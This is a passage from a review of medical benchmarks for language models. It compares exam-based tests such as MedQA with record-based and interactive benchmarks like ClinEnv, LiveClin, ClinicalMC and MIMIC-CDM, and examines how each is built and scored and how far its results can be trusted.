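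*EHRNoteQA* (2024) avoided some of these problems by testing the same 19 models on every benchmark it compared. Three clinicians each marked the models' answers to 100 questions that medical experts had asked about real discharge summaries. The rank correlation between MedQA scores and the clinicians' marks was 0.50, 0.59 or 0.68, depending on the clinician. The correlation was higher for a benchmark built from other discharge summaries (0.73 to 0.81) and close to zero for PubMedQA (0.07 to 0.17). The clinicians' marks correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, even though each clinician had marked different questions, so the models differed consistently in ways that MedQA only partly captured. All the models were open and of modest size, and the task was to find facts in a finished summary, which is much easier than deciding what to do for a patient.

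### Rankings on record-based tests

Larger test suites now include both exam questions and tasks from hospital records. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* compared nine models on 37 benchmarks. Twelve of the 13 new benchmarks its team built use health records. In the table, a model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models that it won, and the other columns give scores from 0 to 1.

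| Model | MedQA | Win rate, all 37 benchmarks | Writing clinical notes | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
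| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The rank correlation between MedQA scores and the overall win rate is about 0.8, much higher than the results from Alaa and colleagues would suggest. MedQA scores also correlate with note writing at about 0.8, but with administrative work, such as assigning billing codes, at only about 0.5. GPT-4o mini has the lowest MedQA score but does as well on administrative work as the two models with the highest win rates. These correlations come from only nine models, and the win rate includes MedQA and several other exam sets, which raises its correlation with MedQA a little. A jury of three language models graded the written notes. In a check on two of the benchmarks, clinicians did not agree very well with one another, and the jury agreed with them to about the same extent.

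*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* also compared its rankings with general ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general rankings to the 44th on the medical suite, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. General ability may explain much of the agreement between tests, but it evidently doesn't fully explain performance on medical tasks.

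Results from late 2026 show that exam questions can become too easy to rank models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models three kinds of task in Chinese. On 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, the worst model answered 311 correctly and the best 318. Scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 on 852 written scenarios, which stated the clinical question and supplied the facts needed to answer it. They ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 on 365 real laboratory reports, which came with little context and no stated problem. The models' ranking on the guideline questions correlated negatively with their rankings on the other two parts, but the correlation is meaningless because only seven questions separated the best model from the worst.

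The low scores on laboratory reports also need careful interpretation. Models picked out the relevant clinical information fairly well (mean 0.77) but did badly at matching it to evidence (0.17). To earn the evidence points, a reply had to state the applicable rule and name a source for it, so a model could understand the report and still lose the points for leaving out the citation. Longer replies also scored higher in a separate test of two models. Even the two open-ended parts ranked the models differently, with a correlation of only 0.19 (confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). OpenEvidence, a system made for clinicians, came seventh on the written scenarios and first on the laboratory reports, although Zhao and colleagues had to test it through its website under different conditions.

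A large gap can remain even when the clinical task has fixed options and the model has all the information it needs. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that give a probability for each answer option at once, without writing out their reasoning. On MedQA, the best of them almost always gave the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. When assigning emergency patients one of five acuity levels, the best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. Models from the same families that write out their answers were 3 to 5 points more accurate on average over 32 tasks, which would not close the 29-point gap with the nurses. Models that reason at greater length might do better.

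### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

Several large studies suggest that exam scores help predict how well human doctors perform, although critics of exam benchmarks sometimes argue as if they don't. John Norcini and colleagues reported in 2014 that international medical graduates with lower USMLE scores had higher death rates among their patients a decade later. In a second study, they linked the scores of doctors in Pennsylvania to 196,881 hospital stays for conditions such as heart failure, pneumonia and stroke. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 5.5% lower odds of the patient dying in hospital.

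Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a method that allows for patients being grouped by doctor and doctors by hospital. Their sample had 150,907 patients, 1,744 doctors and 170 hospitals. They found nearly the same result, 6% lower odds of death (confidence interval 1% to 11%). Since 2.7% of the patients died, this means between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for about 12%. Three of the four authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam.

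The pattern also appears in other exams. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied newly trained hospital doctors who had taken the specialist exam in internal medicine, in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. ABIM, the board that sets the exam, summarizes the study in *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*. According to that summary, the study covered nearly 7,000 doctors and half a million hospital stays, and there were fewer deaths and readmissions among the patients of doctors with higher scores. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results in two postgraduate exams to later sanctions against doctors.

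This evidence doesn't prove that the knowledge tested saves lives, because nobody assigned patients to doctors at random and doctors with high scores may find jobs at better hospitals. Statistical adjustment can only partly remove that difference. The evidence on performance in training is weaker. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on two parts of the exam and supervisors' ratings. It also objects that a patient's outcome depends on a whole team. On balance, the evidence supports a real but small association between exam scores and patient outcomes.

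The same inference is doubtful for a language model, because every doctor in these studies had trained at a medical school and then worked under supervision, where seniors corrected mistakes and could hold back anyone who was unsafe. The studies show that a higher score goes with slightly better outcomes among doctors who already share most of the skills that the exam leaves out. They don't show how a candidate with a top score and no clinical training would perform, because no hospital would let such a person treat patients. A language model resembles that candidate more than it resembles the doctors, so these studies can't replace experiments on models.

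### Replacing exam benchmarks or validating them

In a 2025 article in *NEJM AI*, Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argue against relying on exam benchmarks. According to Science News, they say the tests can't measure clinical ability, miss the complexity of real cases and don't adapt to different kinds of clinical work. They worry that good exam results have raised expectations and are part of the reason hospitals now use the models on patients.

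Raji told Science News that better tests should start from how people use the models. Researchers would interview clinicians about their workflow, record the questions that staff put to a model during a pilot, and have people try to make it fail. Hospitals would publish lists of the AI products they use, and vendors would disclose how they test them. A benchmark for summarising notes would then differ from one for recalling facts. Kim and Yoon's results support using different benchmarks for different tasks, since MedQA scores predicted performance on diagnosis far better than on information extraction. The outcome studies found a modest link between doctors' exam scores and their performance, so Raji goes too far in saying that multiple-choice questions are not indicative even of how real doctors perform.

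Raji is also a co-author of the paper by Alaa and colleagues, which proposes testing benchmarks before using them to test models. Each hospital would run a public benchmark and a comparable task from its own records, then publish only a score for how well the benchmark results predicted the results on its own task. Hospitals, which are often reluctant to share patient records for privacy reasons, would not have to do so. A leaderboard would rank benchmarks by these scores, and developers could choose the ones validated by hospitals like those they hope to sell to. Alaa and colleagues accept that a fixed benchmark can go out of date as medicine changes, but they expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to compare new models, since few researchers can install a model in a hospital to study its effects.

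The proposal would replace an assumption with a measurement, but the hospital would have to do most of the work. It would need a clinical task with trustworthy reference answers, and it could then use that task to compare models directly. The validation score would mainly benefit others who lack such data, and they would need to know which models the hospital had tested. A benchmark that predicted well in 2024 for models ranging from weak to strong might not help choose between two models that both score 96%.

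## Turning a patient's record into a sequence of decisions

A hospital record contains hundreds or thousands of entries but no list of decisions. Anyone who wants to test a model in stages on a real admission has to work out which entries reflect a decision, when the doctor made it, and what the doctor could have known by then. A mistake in any of these steps changes what the test measures, and readers can't detect it from the scores alone.

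Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *CLINENV*. Their benchmark, ClinEnv, puts a model in the place of the doctor in charge during 3,509 real hospital stays. The team divided these stays into 9,297 stages without human annotators, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make most of the divisions. At each stage, the tested model questions four simulated sources of information (the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and old discharge notes) and then submits its choice of drugs, procedures or diagnoses.

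### Building the timeline

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from one US academic hospital. A program that uses no language model turns every row of an admission's data into an event with a time and a source, then sorts them. Admissions average about 1,000 events. The program sets aside the discharge note and the diagnosis codes for the stay because they would reveal the answers.

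Blood tests complicate sorting by time because each test has more than one time. Suppose a nurse draws blood from the woman with abdominal pain at 8.10 pm, the doctor orders a scan at 8.30, and the lactate result arrives at 8.50. A timeline that files the result under 8.10 shows the model a number that the doctor didn't have when choosing the scan. ClinEnv goes down a fixed list of timestamps, starting with the chart time, and uses the first one available. For laboratory tests in MIMIC-IV, the chart time is usually when the sample was taken, so some stages may include results that arrived only after the decision.

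*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in WARD, a smaller benchmark built from 40 patients' hospital histories. WARD stores the time an event happened separately from the time its result became available, and the model sees only results that had already arrived. Clinicians, rather than a program, also identified the benchmark's 240 decision points.

### Finding the decisions and placing them in time

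For ClinEnv, Claude reads the discharge note and lists every decision by the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. It then looks for each decision in the timeline, reading 20 events at a time, and marks the matching event or range of events. The search for the next decision starts just after that point. If Claude reaches the end without a match, the decision gets no place in the timeline.

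Lu and colleagues describe one admission in detail, that of a woman with chest pain, fatigue and anaemia. The pipeline cut it as follows.

| Stage | New events the model can ask about | Event that marks the decision | What the doctors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 58 | 59 | Examined the stomach with a camera (an endoscopy) |
| 1 | 61 to 104 | 106 | Started ferrous gluconate, an iron tablet |
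| 2 | 107 to 145 | 147 | Started tramadol, an opioid painkiller, for rib pain |

The search only moves forward, so it relies on the discharge note listing decisions in the order they happened. Doctors often arrange these notes by problem instead, with everything about the anaemia in one paragraph and everything about the chest pain in the next. If the second paragraph goes back in time, Claude has already passed the right event and may miss the decision or attach it to a later order for the same drug.

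This may have happened with the tramadol. The drug is already among the medications the nurse can report at stage 0, but ClinEnv counts it as started at stage 2. ClinEnv is meant to skip drugs the patient is already taking, but it checks only the events since the previous decision. The label could still be right if the woman had a single dose early on and a new prescription later.

A patient's record can also reveal a decision before the event that marks it. The events visible at stage 0 include an order for a bowel-cleansing solution, which doctors normally give before a colonoscopy. The team had evidently already decided to look for bleeding with a camera, so the order is a strong hint for a model choosing a procedure. Lu and colleagues try to prevent such leaks by scanning up to ten events on either side of the marked one and hiding records of the same drug, procedure or action. The cleansing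 solution is a different item, so the order for it remained visible.

### What the model can see at each stage

Each stage adds the events between the previous decision and the current one, and the model can also ask about anything earlier. Where possible, the pipeline merges stages with fewer than ten events into a neighbouring stage. At the start of each new stage, ClinEnv gives the model the doctors' actual decision from the previous one. A model that failed to choose the endoscopy is therefore told that it took place, and makes its next decision about the patient in the same situation the doctors faced.

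Without this correction, the later record would make little sense, because the blood results at stage 1 reflect the treatment the woman actually received. The drawback is that an answer at one stage doesn't affect the next, so mistakes can't build up.

The simulated sources don't always have information about earlier events. In a published transcript, GPT-5.4 asked at stage 1 whether the woman had had an endoscopy. The simulated patient said she didn't think so, and the simulated nurse found no record of one, although endoscopy was the decision at stage 0. Each source is a language model that can read only its own extract of the record, and neither extract seems to have included the procedure. Another weakness is that the patient's account of her illness almost certainly comes from the discharge note, which was written with hindsight. The only other notes in ClinEnv are radiology reports.

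In the last stage, the model normally has to give the diagnoses. The reference answers are the codes that the hospital assigned to the stay, but the timeline contains no evidence for some of them, so no model could find them. Claude therefore reads the timeline in windows of 100 events, starting a new window every 50 events, and keeps a code only if at least one window contains evidence of the condition or its treatment. The windows overlap so that a boundary is less likely to separate two related clues.

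This check removes impossible questions but favours easy ones. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, acid reflux and diabetes are among the most common reference diagnoses, and a daily tablet on the patient's drug list is enough to support any of them. A model can often use the list to infer a condition that another doctor diagnosed years ago.

### Scoring a stage

ClinEnv gives the model the number of drugs, procedures or diagnoses to submit. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the submissions with reference answers of the same type to give the highest total score. Lu and colleagues report the result as F1, which combines the share of submissions that are right with the share of reference answers that the model found. Because both lists have the same length, F1 for a stage is the average score of its pairs.

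For a drug, the model must first choose the right action: start, stop, switch or adjust. The wrong action scores zero, even with the right drug. If the action is right, the score depends on how much of the drug's ATC code matches the reference answer's. ATC is an international classification that sorts drugs by body system and then into ever narrower groups. The examples below are derived from each drug's code, with the ferrous gluconate from stage 1 as the reference answer.

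| Narrowest group shared | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same drug | 1.0 | Ferrous gluconate |
| Chemical subgroup | 0.8 | Ferrous sulfate, another iron tablet |
| Pharmacological class | 0.6 | Iron by injection |
| Therapeutic group | 0.3 | Folic acid, a vitamin for a different anaemia |
| Body system | 0.1 | Heparin, which prevents clots |
| None | 0 | Tramadol |

GPT-5.4 chose ferrous sulfate at this stage, which earns 0.8. Suppose a single stage had required both the iron and the tramadol, and the model had chosen ferrous sulfate and oxycodone, another opioid. The best pairing matches iron with iron (0.8) and opioid with opioid (0.6), so the stage would score (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7.

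Partial credit is fairer than requiring the exact drug, but the ATC groups don't always reflect which drugs can replace each other. Ibuprofen is grouped with drugs for muscles and joints, while acetaminophen is grouped with drugs for the nervous system. A model that starts a patient on one when the doctor chose the other scores zero, even though many patients in pain could take either.

Diagnoses need an extra step because the model submits them as free text. A search program finds the 15 closest entries in ICD, the standard catalogue of disease and procedure codes, and a language model picks one. ClinEnv then compares this code and all the broader categories above it with the reference code and its categories:

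score = 2 × (entries in both sets) / (entries in the first set + entries in the second set)

Suppose the reference is iron-deficiency anaemia from blood loss, and that each code has three categories above it. A model that answers "iron-deficiency anaemia, unspecified" shares all three categories but not the code itself, and scores 2 × 3/8 = 0.75. "Anaemia, unspecified" shares only the broadest category, which covers all blood diseases, and scores 0.25, as would a wrong diagnosis from another part of the same chapter. ClinEnv scores procedures the same way. The search covers both the ninth and tenth editions of ICD, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they compare codes from different editions.

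### Diagnoses and management

All seven models that Lu and colleagues tested scored much higher on stages that asked only for diagnoses than on management stages, which ask for drugs or procedures.

| Model | All stages | Diagnosis stages | Management stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
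| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that recognising what a patient has is far easier than deciding what to do about it. Some of the gap probably comes from the benchmark itself. Models name diagnoses at the end of the stay, when the record already shows the treatments, but they have to choose each treatment before seeing it. Drugs are also scored under a different rule from diagnoses and procedures. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 on procedures and only 0.10 on drugs.

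The requirement to choose the right action explains part of the low drug score. The models chose the right action for 53 to 73% of drugs, and Lu and colleagues treat the requirement as largely met. But 79% of the drug decisions in ClinEnv are to start something, so a model that always answered "start" would have chosen the right action more often than any of the seven. GPT-5.4 chose the right action 56% of the time and scored zero on the rest. Even when it chose the right action, its average score was only about 0.17, so it usually chose a drug quite unlike the doctors' one.

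Scores also fall as a case goes on. GPT-5.4's score on management stages dropped from 0.21 at the first to below 0.03 by the fourth, which Lu and colleagues attribute to weaker reasoning late in a case. The drop could also have other causes. Patients who need four or more management decisions may be harder to treat, and because each search starts where the last one ended, one misplaced decision can push later ones out of position.

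A doctor's score on ClinEnv would help to separate these explanations, but no doctors took the test. Even an excellent physician would score well below 1, because ClinEnv counts a reasonable alternative as a miss if the patient's own doctors chose something else. Three physicians' answers at 50 decision points in WARD give a rough idea of how far below. Their F1 for choosing the next actions was 19 percentage points higher than the models' average. The models averaged about 12% on the full benchmark, so the physicians scored about 31% if those 50 decision points are typical.

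WARD also shows the same weakness in newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Across 12 models, the median F1 was 48% for picking out the relevant evidence, 18% for describing the patient's current state and 12% for the next actions. The best model on next actions, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 25%.

ClinEnv also has a direct mode, in which the model receives all the events for a stage at once and only has to decide. Scores in this mode could have shown how much of the difficulty lies in gathering information, but Lu and colleagues report none. A low score in the interactive mode could therefore mean that a model asked the wrong questions or that it made poor use of the answers.

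### Two design choices in ClinEnv

Lu and colleagues defend using a language model to build the cases by arguing that the answers come from the record. Claude finds and classifies a decision, and a program then copies the drug name or code from the hospital's tables. This prevents invented drugs, but a real drug can still appear at the wrong stage, which makes the reference answer just as wrong. Claude also decides whether an order counts as a start, stop, switch or adjustment, and the whole drug score depends on that label. Lu and colleagues say their method of construction guarantees the quality of the cases, but only a human check of a sample could show how often the method fails.

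The other choice is to tell the model how many answers to submit, which was meant to keep mistakes about format and number out of the score. But at stage 0 of the example, the model is told to choose exactly one procedure, whereas the doctors had to consider whether the woman needed one at all. Doing nothing is never the right answer in ClinEnv, so the benchmark can't reveal whether a model would overtreat patients. In WARD, the model does have to decide whether to investigate, treat, wait or stop, and the best model was right 72% of the time.

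### Staged exams from new case reports

A published case report already describes a patient's care in order, which makes it easier to divide into steps than a database. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used reports from the first half of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model turned each one into an opening scene, limited to what was known when the patient arrived, and three to six questions with ten options each. Every question adds new findings, and the sequence runs from the first assessment through diagnosis and treatment to follow-up. About 42% of the questions require reading an image or a table.

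Wang and colleagues checked the cases much more thoroughly than Lu and colleagues did. They used a second copy of o3 to criticise the questions and send them back for revision, and a third to reject any that contradicted the report or that a reader couldn't answer from the information shown. Then 239 physicians reviewed what was left. The finished benchmark has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

In a test on 200 reports, physicians accepted 84.5% of the material that o3 wrote alone. The automatic checks raised this rate to 93% after the criticism and to 98.4% for material that the third copy had also approved. Material that physicians wrote passed 92.5% of the time. Placing decisions in a timeline is a different task from writing questions, but the 84.5% rate suggests that cases built by a single unchecked model may contain a fair number of errors.

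A LiveClin case counts as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. The best model, o3, did this in 35.7% of cases, and GPT-5 in 35.5%. Accuracy on individual questions can be much higher than these figures. With 4.7 questions per case, a model that gets each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 35% of cases right. Wang and colleagues also had 78 physicians answer 100 of the cases under the same rule. The senior group did best, and o3 and GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the less senior attending physicians.

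As a model works through a case, it sees its own earlier answers, right or wrong, but the facts in each new question come from the published report. A model that picked the wrong operation will therefore be given details of the recovery from the right one. The reviewers judged whether a reader could solve each question partly from the answers to earlier ones. A question that passed this check may be harder, or confusing, for a model that has answered an earlier one incorrectly.

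Wang and colleagues plan to replace all the cases every six months, so that models can't have seen them in training. In a pilot study, GPT-5 completed up to 45% of cases published before its training data ended, but its completion rate was almost 10 percentage points lower on later cases. The drop could be because the model remembered the older reports or because it lacked newer medical knowledge. No physicians checked the pilot cases.

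### Several courses of one illness

Most staged tests stop once the patient has a diagnosis and a treatment. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) continues through later rounds of care, called courses, in which the doctor re-examines the patient, judges whether the treatment is working and changes it if necessary. A case begins with the choice of hospital department and ends with the final diagnosis. The benchmark has 1,275 cases in Chinese, from hospital records, and 5,804 in English, from published case reports. Hou and colleagues report an average of 3.42 courses per Chinese case and 5.11 per English case, but their breakdown of the Chinese cases, most of which have only two courses, implies an average of about 2.4.

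GPT-4o built much of the benchmark. It rewrote the English case reports as hospital records and divided the treatment in cases in both languages into dated notes. The sources lacked an initial treatment plan, so GPT-4o wrote one, which served as a reference answer. Medical students checked the results, and clinicians reviewed samples. In a further check of 4,000 cases, 93.3% met all six quality criteria, and the team corrected the others.

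To show that the rewritten reports resemble real records, Hou and colleagues measured their perplexity using a model trained on real discharge summaries. Perplexity is low when the model predicts a text well. The original case reports scored 72 and the rewritten ones 6, while real summaries from two hospital collections scored 3 and 6. This shows that GPT-4o can imitate the style of a hospital note, but not that the events happened in the order given or that a doctor on the ward would have written down the same facts.

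The overall score averages 11 measures, ranging from choosing a department to justifying the final diagnosis. The highest scores were 49.8% in English (Mixtral-8x22B) and 48.2% in Chinese (Qwen3-Next-80B). As in ClinEnv, treatment was much harder than diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on the final diagnosis in English, but its treatment plans shared only 12% of their items with the reference in the first course and 2% in later courses.

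The human comparison is weak. It relies on one medical student, who answered 100 sampled questions and scored 87.5% in English and 85% in Chinese. The student's later treatments overlapped with the English reference by 92%, while no model exceeded about 10%. This agreement is surprising, given how often WARD's physicians differed from the reference actions. The gap between 50% and 87% is therefore an unreliable measure of how far models are from doctors.

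Unlike ClinEnv, ClinicalMC can be used to study how errors spread from one task to the next. In the static setting, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier tasks. In the dynamic setting, it continues from its own answers, and an error invalidates everything that follows in the case. Hou and colleagues ran the dynamic setting on 100 sampled cases.

| Cases | Model | Static | Dynamic |
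|---|---|---|---|
| English | Apollo2-7B | 43.9% | 30.2% |
| English | Mixtral-8x22B | 49.8% | 36.8% |
| English | Qwen-turbo | 49.7% | 40.6% |
| Chinese | HuatuoGPT2-34B | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Chinese | GPT-4o-mini | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The English results fit the idea that early mistakes make later decisions worse. Mixtral's score for the final diagnosis fell from 88% to 25%. The Chinese results are puzzling, because a rule that cancels answers after an error shouldn't raise a model's score. Hou and colleagues suggest that in shorter cases a model's earlier answers provide useful context. However, much of the rise comes from recommending the first examinations, where all three models gained at least 30 points. That task comes second in the case, when there is hardly any earlier work to use as context. The sample may have been easier than the full set,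 or the scoring may have differed. Running both settings on the same 100 cases would have made the comparison more reliable.

### Hospital records and case reports as sources

Hospital records document routine care, but they have gaps. Doctors rarely write down the options they rejected, and a record has no results for tests that nobody ordered. When Hou and colleagues screened 6,947 Chinese records, they discarded more than a quarter because key information, such as the complaint, diagnosis or treatment, was missing. Discarding these records makes a benchmark easier to score but leaves out the badly documented cases that a model would have to handle in practice.

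Case reports have gaps too. Hou and colleagues dropped over half of the 37,357 English reports that described several complete courses, either because the reports lacked details such as an admission diagnosis or because the patient never received a diagnosis. *ClinVerse* (2026), which presents another simulated hospital, notes that simulations based on online or published cases can offer only the examinations those cases cover.

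Patient selection is a bigger problem for case reports. Physicians classed 84% of LiveClin's cases as rare. Wang and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because most models' scores on rare and common cases were within five points of each other, and GPT-5 scored about 35% on both. But journals prefer unusual patients even when the disease is common, so the patients in LiveClin's 226 "common" cases are not ordinary either. The benchmark also draws roughly equal numbers of cases from 72 groups of diseases, which makes it useful for finding gaps in a model's knowledge but unsuitable for estimating how often the model would be right on a normal ward.

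Selecting patients by outcome can also distort a benchmark. For both languages, Hou and colleagues removed patients who died, and for English they also removed patients who didn't improve. The remaining cases can test whether a model adjusts a treatment that isn't working yet, but not whether it recognises that further treatment won't help.

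## Making the model ask for information

Interactive benchmarks make the model choose what to find out, whereas LiveClin's questions supply the next findings whatever the model answered before. In an interactive benchmark, the model starts with little more than the patient's complaint and requests the history, an examination, blood tests or a scan. A program or a second language model looks up each answer in the patient's file, as ClinEnv's four simulated sources do. In most of these benchmarks, the model also decides when it has enough information to give a diagnosis.

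For the woman with abdominal pain, such a test could show whether a model asks about her tablets, orders the angiogram, and waits for the result. Running the same model on the same patients with the whole file in view helps to show whether its errors come from asking for information poorly or from using the answers poorly. There is no such result for ClinEnv.

### Llama 2 models and 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

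*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on real hospital records. Its benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, uses the same Boston hospital database as ClinEnv. It covers 2,400 emergency patients, each with one of four diseases. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis, and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Radiologists often name the disease in their conclusions, so the team kept only the findings section of each radiology report and blanked out any other mention of the disease.

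The model first receives the history of the present illness. It then writes out its reasoning and requests a physical examination, specific laboratory tests, or a scan of a particular type and body region. A program returns the matching results, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. The model does not have to request the history, which a doctor has already taken. That history comes from the discharge summary, so it reflects some hindsight.

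Hager and colleagues read the database's terms of use as ruling out commercial models such as GPT-4, because using them would have meant sending patient data to outside companies. They tested three open models based on Llama 2, each with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Two medical versions of Llama 2 produced nonsense in the interactive format, so the researchers tested them only with all the information supplied.

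| Model | Accuracy, all information supplied | Accuracy, gathering its own | Asked for a physical examination | Recognised a low laboratory value | Recognised a high laboratory value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 98.1% | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 45.8% | 24.1% |

All three models scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to gather the information themselves. In that setting, they correctly diagnosed 75 to 82% of appendicitis cases but only 34 to 48% of cases of each of the other diseases. Appendicitis is easier partly because the radiologist usually described a swollen or fluid-filled appendix outright.

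The models often did not order tests that clinical guidelines require. OASST ordered pancreatic enzymes, the standard blood test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with the disease and diagnosed 44.1% of those patients. Llama 2 Chat requested a physical examination almost every time, as the guidelines recommend, but still had the lowest accuracy.

The last two columns of the table come from a separate and much simpler task. The models were given a laboratory value and its normal range, and had to classify the value as below, within or above that range. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and two of the six scores are below that.

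The order of the evidence also affected the models' accuracy. Hager and colleagues presented the examination, laboratory results and scans in every possible order, with the content unchanged. For a single disease, accuracy varied by up to 18 points. Averaged over the four diseases, the range was 8.4 points for Llama 2 Chat, 4.3 for OASST and 3.5 for WizardLM. Extra evidence often lowered accuracy. For example, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis was 21.6 points higher with only the history and laboratory results than with the complete file.

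If these models sometimes do better with less evidence, missing evidence can't fully explain the 11 to 13 points they lost in the interactive version. They could hold only about 2,400 words at a time, so they had to summarise earlier findings as they went. Their requests also contained a formatting mistake once every two to four patients, and named a tool that didn't exist once every two to five. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper on the same data, points out that OASST's instructions listed neither the possible diagnoses nor the available tests. Some of the loss therefore probably reflects trouble with the software and the instructions rather than poor clinical judgement.

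Four hospital doctors read 80 of the cases with all the information supplied. Three trainees in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. The doctors did not take the interactive version, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost on it.

### Newer models on the same hospital's records

In November 2026, members of the same group returned to these records in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), using language models and simple rules to turn 300,720 discharge summaries into searchable tables. They then repeated the version of MIMIC-CDM that supplies all the information, this time including Google's Gemini models through a cloud service that keeps no data. They also built a new interactive test with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases.

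| Model | Four diseases, all information supplied | 19 diseases, gathering its own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal reasoning | 87.4% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high reasoning | 88.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, no reasoning | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B, with reasoning | 89.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% | 51.3% |

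With all the information supplied, newer models do far better than those of 2024. Even Qwen3.5 2B, with 2 billion parameters, beats that year's 70-billion-parameter models, and the larger new models score about as well as the four doctors did on their 80 cases. A few points of the improvement may come from a difference in averaging. The 2024 figures weight the four diseases equally, whereas the new ones appear to pool all the patients, which gives more weight to appendicitis, the largest and easiest group.

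The effect of gathering information is less clear because the two columns cover different patients and diseases, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. The new interactive test also gives the model the names of all 19 diseases, which restores some of the help that answer options provide. Schwethelm and colleagues did not rerun the original interactive task. The small Qwen model's results suggest that gathering information is a separate difficulty. The model reads a complete file nearly as well as the others, but almost a third of its requests in the interactive test were repeats or exceeded the limits.

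Models vary widely in how often they request the tests that guidelines recommend. Schwethelm and colleagues checked how often each model obtained at least one result from every category of blood test needed for pancreatitis. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 94% of cases, and Qwen3.6 with reasoning in only 20%. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate fell from 79% to 47% and it made roughly half as many requests, but its overall accuracy rose. A model can evidently skip a recommended test and still name the disease, particularly when it knows the list of possible diseases. Skipping the test may still be unsafe, because some of these tests show how severe the pancreatitis is.

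Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, provide a cleaner measurement of the cost of gathering information. Their benchmark, EDBench-CP, contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain from the same database, and they tested ten open models on 400 of them. The model names the diagnosis in its own words, and an LLM judge, a language model used to grade another model's output, scores it from 1 to 5. Each model worked through the same patients under three conditions: with only the information available on arrival, with the tests it chose to order, and with every recorded result at once. The share of the available benefit that a model obtained is

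(score with its own tests − score on arrival) / (score with everything − score on arrival)

Suppose a model scores 2.5 with only the information available on arrival, 3.1 after choosing its own tests, and 3.7 with all the information. It has gained 0.6 of a possible 1.2 points, or half. Most of the ten models gained between two fifths and four fifths of the possible points, so having to choose tests still lowered their scores considerably in late 2026. The strongest commercial models were not among the ten and might lose fewer points.

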